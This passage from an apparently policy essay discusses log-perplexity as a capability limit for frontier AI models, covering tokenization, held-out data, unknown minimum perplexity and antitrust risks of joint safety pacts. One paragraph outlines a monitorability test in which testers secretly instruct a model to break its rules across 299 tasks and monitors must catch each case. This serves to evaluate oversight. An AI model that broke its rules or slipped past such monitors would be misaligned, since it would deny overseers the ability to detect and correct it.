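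Scores are also hard to compare between companies, because each may divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a document equally well, each with a total uncertainty of 800 units. If one divides the document into 1,000 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.80. If the other divides it into 1,250, its log-perplexity is 0.64, which looks much better. Dividing the total by the document's length in bytes would solve this, as Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested doing.

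Companies would also need a common set of text that none of them had trained on. Microsoft could compare its model directly with OpenAI's because it uses the same tokens and OpenAI gave it access to the test data. Other developers lack that access, and OpenAI's models may have an advantage on OpenAI's code. An independent body could hold a secret set of documents and test every company's model on it.

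Another difficulty is that nobody knows the lowest possible log-perplexity, which must be above zero because some text is impossible to predict. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 37.5% of the avoidable uncertainty if the minimum were 0.60, but only 13% if it were 0.30. A limit of 0.70 could therefore permit a large advance or a modest one.

The most serious objection is that perplexity has no established connection to any particular harm. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could tell in advance which abilities would appear at which score. A developer therefore cannot derive a perplexity limit from a risk limit, the way Alder derived its limit on success rate. Perplexity makes more sense as a signal for when to stop and run other tests. OpenAI proposes using it with other evaluations but has not specified which.

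The condition for going further, "monitorability", also needs a test of its own. For example, outside testers could secretly instruct a model to break its rules in 299 independent tasks and require the company's monitors to catch every case. Catching all 299 would support a miss rate below 1%, but only for the kinds of violation the testers had thought of.

### Competition law and the advantage to incumbents

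American law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A joint promise not to train better models could look like a promise not to compete on quality. Good intentions may not be a sufficient defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected public safety as a justification for an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. Lawyers have published guidance on this risk, including *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026).

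A statute that sets the limit or clearly permits the agreement carries the least legal risk. Without one, companies would face less risk if an independent body developed the standard openly, and if they exchanged test results but not prices, launch dates or product plans. A developer can also adopt and publish a limit on its own. This involves no agreement, but the developer alone bears the burden of being stricter.

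Others worry that the largest companies would write the rules to suit themselves. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, criticised Amodei's plan on these grounds and argued that the regulator was its single point of failure. According to Freedom Bunker, he objected that Amodei spends pages on controlling AI and none on controlling the officials who could shut it down, and that expensive rules would protect companies that can afford many lawyers.

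Exempting models below the frontier, as Hassabis suggests, would partly answer this objection. A limit on capability would also restrict the leaders first. If the limit were a log-perplexity of 0.70, a company at 0.76 could improve by 0.06 before it had to stop, while Microsoft could improve by 0.119, about twice as much. But the leaders would keep their customers and income while they waited, and a newcomer that reached the limit would face the same costly requirements with less money. The independent body could reduce this advantage by offering its tests for free and giving smaller developers and the public a vote on the limit.
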